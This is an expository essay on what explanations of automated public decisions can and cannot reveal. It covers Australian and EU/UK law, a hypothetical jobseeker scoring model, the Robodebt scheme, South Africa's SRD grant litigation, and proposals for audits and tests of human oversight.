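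Australia's common law, like England's, contains no general duty to give reasons, as the High Court of Australia confirmed in *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986). Parliament had already created a duty for many federal decisions in the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. Under section 13, a person affected by such a decision can ask for a written statement of the findings, the evidence behind them and the reasons.

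Automation can make it unclear whether there is a decision to explain. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to reduce what a man owed. A majority of the Federal Court judges who heard the appeal held that the letter was not a binding decision, because the official had not gone through the mental process of reaching one. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's.

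From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations covered by the Act to say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make using personal information. The duty also covers decisions made by people if a program does something "substantially and directly related" to the decision, which could well include the caseworker's score. This is wider than Article 22C, but it requires a general notice, not an explanation of anyone's case.

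### What the office must tell the jobseeker

The woman's rights depend on how the office reached its decision. The table is based on the assumption that losing a place affects her significantly enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. The office might dispute that assumption.

| Who decides | In an EU country | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with nobody meaningfully involved | The office needs a law that authorises this. It must tell her that the decision was automated and explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. | The office must give her information about the decision and let her make representations, get a person to intervene and contest the result. |
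| The caseworker, who relies heavily on the score | A court may treat the decision as automated, as in the SCHUFA case. She may also have a right to an explanation under Article 86. | Article 22C applies only if the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful. |
| The caseworker, using her own judgment | She may get reasons under national law, and an explanation under Article 86 if it covers the model. Austrian case law gives her no right to the logic under Article 15. | Article 22C does not apply. She may get reasons if a statute or fairness requires them. |

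If an authority in an EU country leaves the decision to the model, a good letter could be short. It might list the facts the model used about her, give her score of 60% and the threshold of 65%, and say that one more period of unemployment on her record would have raised her score above the threshold. The authority should rerun the model to confirm that last point before sending the letter. A printout of the model's weights would not be enough, nor would a list of factors without their effects.

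If the caseworker makes a real decision in an EU country, the letter should give the caseworker's reasons, based on the woman's circumstances and the office's rules. Where Article 86 applies, the woman can also ask what part the score played. An honest answer might be that the caseworker saw a recommendation against support, discussed the woman's work record with her, and agreed with the recommendation. In the UK, the woman may receive only the reasons and may not know that a model was involved.

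In both places she can ask for a copy of her personal data, no matter who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union treated CK's credit profile as data that CK could obtain this way, and the 60% is the same sort of data. The copy should also show whether the office's file is missing the period of unemployment that would have put her over the threshold.

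## What can an explanation not show about a public decision?

Suppose the woman who scored 60% gets a letter that explains her score and describes the model perfectly, which attributions and self-explanations often fail to do. She still can't tell from the letter whether the office should have refused her a place.

The letter explains an output, but a justification has to show that the refusal was lawful and defensible. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, use "justification" more broadly, for whether an authority can defend using the model at all. They distinguish this from what a person needs to get a single decision revoked. To justify using the model, the authority carries the burden of proof, and experts have to use validation, audits and monitoring to establish that the model is reliable. When a person disputes a single decision,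 she carries the burden and has to find the error herself.

### What a true explanation leaves open

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, provide notation that makes the gap precise. Applied to the office:

- y is what happens to the jobseeker: 1 if she is still out of work after a year, and 0 if not.
- x is her true record, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with that record stays out of work.
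- x̃ is the record in the office's file, and p̂(x̃) is the model's estimate from it.
- τ is the threshold, here 0.65.

The system recommends a place if p̂(x̃) is at least τ. A faithful explanation describes how the model computed 0.60 from x̃. It contains nothing about x, p or y, and it doesn't show whether y is the right outcome to predict or τ the right threshold.

The file may be wrong, so that x̃ differs from x. If the file leaves out a period of unemployment, the letter accurately describes a calculation that used a better work history than hers.

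The office may also be predicting the wrong thing. Suppose the law requires it to give places to the people whom support would help most, and support would lower a seriously ill man's risk from 95% to 93% and the woman's from 60% to 40%. The model ranks people by risk, so it puts him far ahead of her even though support would help her more. Both explanations can still be flawless. Huang and Grote mention a well-known medical case of this kind, in which spending on patients' health care was a poor measure of how much care they needed.

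The letter also does not establish that the rule is lawful. Only the law determines whether the office may consider her age, or whether a manager may change the threshold to save money.

Unequal errors are even harder to see. Suppose that among people who stayed out of work for a year, the model had scored 20% of the men and 40% of the women below the threshold. Each woman's explanation could be true, and someone who read all 2,000 of the year's explanations would still not find the gap, because they contain scores but not what happened to people afterwards.

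Finally, the refusal can be right in one sense and wrong in another. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision *epistemically* correct if it follows from the true probability and the chosen threshold, and *normatively* correct if it matches what actually happens. If the 60% estimate is exactly right, refusing the woman is epistemically correct, but 60 of every 100 women like her whom the office refuses will still be out of work a year later.

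### Robodebt: a rule anyone could follow

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong without any opaque model. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the later public inquiry, the scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year and relied heavily on "income averaging", which treated a person's annual income from tax records as if they had earned it evenly through the year. But benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight.

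A hypothetical claimant earns $26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and receives a benefit for the other 13. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging her income over all 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 45 cents for each dollar earned, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, and bills her for $5,850 that she does not owe.

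An explanation of this debt would fit in two sentences, and she could check it with a calculator. This would help her somewhat, because she would see at once that the calculation wrongly assumed she had earned $1,000 in the fortnights when she had no job. If she still had her payslips, she could prove it. But the explanation would not show that the government had no legal power to raise a debt this way, so a claimant who had thrown away her payslips might see the false assumption and still pay.

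The legal journal LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", but the scheme went ahead the next year. Tribunals then ruled against averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it until 2019. Some claimants therefore found grounds to appeal and won, but each ruling applied only to that person's debt, so averaging continued for everyone else.

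The Federal Court found the Robodebt scheme unlawful in late 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and a settlement of $1.2 billion followed. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a ministerial statement, counts more than 500,000 victims, presumably because it includes people who were harmed but repaid nothing.

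Even a perfect account of how the software calculated a debt would have left out what the public inquiry found after hearing 115 witnesses. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

### South Africa's relief grant

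South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8 million working-age people with little or no income. Software checks each applicant against government databases and her bank account. If more than R624 arrives in the account during the month, the software refuses her the grant.

Suppose an applicant earns R400 from odd jobs, and her sister sends her R500 to pass on to their mother. A good explanation would be "Your account received R900 in March, and the limit is R624." She would immediately see that the R500 had been wrongly counted as her income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that deposits could be temporary loans or money received for somebody else.

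Knowing this would hardly have helped her until a court intervened, because the regulations did not let applicants use new evidence on appeal. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa held that this restriction was unconstitutional. The judge deleted the word "not" from the rule that an applicant "may not" rely on new evidence. The government had conceded during the case that the appeal process was too narrow.

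The judge also ruled on two matters that the explanation would have left out: the meaning of "income" and the government's purpose. The system counted every deposit, but the judge held that "income" covers only money received regularly from work, business or investments. The R900 could therefore be an accurate total of deposits that were not all income. On the government's purpose, the judge accepted that a scheme of this size runs a huge risk of abuse, but concluded that officials persisted with the bank checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He declared both the bank checks and the database checks invalid.

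An explanation of one refusal also can't show how many other refusals were wrong. The judgment cites a 2021 research report which suggested that the system, relying partly on unemployment data more than a year old, was falsely rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the organisations that brought the case cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for applicants' appeals. The 99% rate would prove little by itself, since most of those appeals might have been hopeless, but people who can't submit new evidence will usually lose even when they are right.

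The government disputes much of this. Its social development department called bank verification "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for finding out an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026), and the treasury argued that no other method was as reliable. The rulings may be overturned, since the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

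### Three objections to a legal duty to explain

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that lawmakers should not rely on post hoc explanations of opaque models. They object first that such explanations don't reliably guide action. In their invented example, a law school uses a neural network to admit students and explains its decisions with a simple formula that imitates the network. The formula works well for typical applicants. But an applicant with a nearly perfect admission test score would conclude from it that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

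Second, the explanations don't give the actual reasons for a decision. Babic and Cohen compare them to the explanation a court clerk might give after looking over a judge's morning of parole hearings. The clerk notices that every prisoner granted parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells a man who was turned down that he was denied because he had no diploma. This fits the morning's decisions, but the clerk doesn't know whether the judge cared about diplomas.

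The third objection concerns blame, which depends on why somebody acted. A doctor who orders needless tests to make money deserves blame even if one test happens to find a tumour. Babic and Cohen think an explanation constructed after the decision cannot support such judgments, and may lead people to resent a model for a reason that played no part in its output.

Babic and Cohen discuss a reply from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks that the reasons given for a decision must be legitimate but need not be the real ones. On this view, a bank that refuses a loan may cite the applicant's low credit score if the score is in fact low, even if its model relied on something else. Babic and Cohen answer with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences because of racism and cites their lack of remorse each time. Lack of remorse may be a good reason, but this judge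 never uses it against white defendants. They accept that the law can't demand judges' real motives, because judges often can't know them, but they think it can demand an interpretable model's reasons because those are available.

Even so, they would not require interpretable models everywhere, because some of these models are less accurate. They tentatively support banning opaque models where procedural justice or democratic freedoms are at stake. Such a ban would probably cover many welfare decisions.

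The argument against false explanations is strong, but it would not have ruled out Robodebt. The averaging rule was simple enough for claimants to predict what it would do, and it was the real reason for their debts, so neither of the first two objections applied to it. The officials who pressed on with the scheme deserved the blame, but a claimant could not have learned from the formula what those officials knew. A public authority needs reasons that are both real and lawful. Hadfield's standard could fail to detect the racist judge, and an interpretable model can apply an unlawful rule.

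### Can the jobseeker tell that her own decision was wrong?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods can't tell people whether the model got their own case wrong. They examined counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which lists facts that are enough on their own to produce the output. People can compare such explanations with their own sense of how the world works, but this reveals only that the model makes an error somewhere near their case.

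Suppose the woman is 47, and the office truthfully tells her that she would have scored 66% at 45. This looks absurd to her, because older jobseekers usually find it harder to get work. If she is right, at least one of the two scores is wrong. If her own score is too low, she should have had a place. But if her score is correct and the one for a 45-year-old is too high, the office was right to refuse her. So she has found a fault in the model, but she can't show that it affected the decision about her.

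The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should persuade an authority by its own standards:

- **Wrong data.** The file leaves out a period of unemployment, and with the correct record she would have scored 67%.
- **Overruling evidence.** She is about to have an operation that will keep her from working for most of the year, and the model has no field for this.
- **Conflicting models.** The office could have chosen any of ten equally good models, and six of them would have put her above the threshold.

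The last of these is the hardest to act on, because many people near the threshold could make the same complaint and there are not enough places for all of them. They include some people whose places depend on which model the office happened to choose.

The usual reply is that explanations still help people find grounds for an appeal, as Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals. The first item on the list supports this. An explanation can direct a jobseeker to the entry that mattered, as it directed the caseworker to the missing foreign certificate. Freiesleben and colleagues show that an explanation is not enough to overturn a decision, but it may still be a good place to start looking.

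Whether a counterfactual helps her find an error in her file depends partly on luck, because the software picks which fact to change. If she is told that one more period of unemployment would have got her a place, she will probably notice that the office has missed one. If she is told instead that she would have got a place without her vocational qualification, she has no reason to think about her work history. Huang and Grote consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data for reasons like this. Checking a copy of her whole file would be more thorough but slower.

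They suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes a similar legal right, which would let people test changed inputs and use the results in an appeal without seeing the model's internal workings. The woman could add the missing period, see the score rise to 67%, and attach the result to her complaint. She would be running the auditor's rerun test on her own case. But this tests only the model, so Robodebt's claimants would have seen the same unlawful formula applied to different numbers. The South African case also shows that evidence is of little use if nobody receiving it is allowed to consider it.

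### Seeming fair

Explanations can also make people more satisfied with a decision, whether or not it is a good one. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to read about three decisions by public authorities: one on an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, one on a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and one on a student applying for a master's course. Some participants saw a notice with an official's signature, and others saw one stating that the decision was fully automated. The reasons given in the notices also varied, and some notices gave none.

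Participants then rated the fairness of each decision and of the procedure from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average rating compared with a notice without reasons.

| Reasons in the notice | Official decided | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| The authority followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
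| The criteria, and why this case did not meet them | +0.82 | +1.22 |

When no reasons were given, people rated automated decisions more than half a point lower than an official's. When the notice explained how the criteria applied to the individual case, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker and the student.

Participants were being reasonable, because someone who receives reasons is better able to understand and dispute a decision, and that is part of fair treatment. Henning and Langenbach also point out that people comply and cooperate more with authorities whose procedures they consider fair.

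The ratings rose by as much as 1.2 points even though the decisions stayed the same. Participants could not check whether the authority had its facts right, whether its criteria were lawful, or whether it treated other applicants equally. Even the statement about "applicable regulations" raised ratings, although any authority can print it on any letter, and it would have been false on a Robodebt notice based only on averaging.

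Greater acceptance can do harm when a decision is wrong. A woman who finds her refusal fair has less reason to appeal and get the missing period of unemployment added. The experiment did not measure whether people would have appealed, but if complaints fall after an authority adds explanations, it should not take this as evidence that its decisions have improved.

### What would reveal each problem

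The office can investigate everything the letter leaves open, but it needs a different method for each question.

| Question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Are the recorded facts right? | Letting jobseekers see their files, and auditing a random sample against certificates and employers' records |
| Is the model predicting what the law cares about? | Validation against the law's actual aim, such as a trial of whom support helps most |
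| Is the rule lawful? | Independent legal review before launch, and a court if someone disputes it |
| Do errors fall unequally? | Error rates for each group, based on what later happened to people |
| Is this decision right? | An appeal to somebody who can consider new evidence and change the result |

Audits and appeals find different people. Suppose the office checks 200 random files and finds the wrong qualification in 14. This suggests about 140 errors among the 2,000 people it scores each year, though the true number could plausibly be from 80 to 230. Perhaps five of the people affected would ever have complained. But an audit of qualifications won't find the woman who has an operation next month, because the office will know about it only if she tells someone.

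Legal review works only if the authority acts on it. Robodebt had a legal review and the advice was correct, but the government did not follow it. Publishing such advice before a system starts would make it harder to ignore, although a government that wants the savings may look for a lawyer who will approve the system.

Green argues that rules requiring a human overseer, such as a caseworker, usually assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests they often can't. Such a rule can make a faulty system look safe and leave the blame for an error with the official who failed to catch it. Green therefore wants agencies to test human oversight before they rely on it. Agencies would also have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and the public or its representatives would review that case before an agency could adopt the system.

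As a basic test, the office could plant 40 known errors in old files and count how many the caseworkers correct. If they correct 10, the office can't defend the system by saying that a person checks every recommendation. The test should include errors that no explanation would reveal, such as a recommendation that overlooks a signed job contract mentioned only in the interview notes.

This would delay the system and cost money, and some agencies would treat it as paperwork. The cost can be modest for a tool that only suggests whom to phone first, and much greater for one that can stop somebody's income. Before sending the first debt notice, Robodebt's officials would have had to state publicly why they thought averaging was lawful, despite already having advice that it was not.
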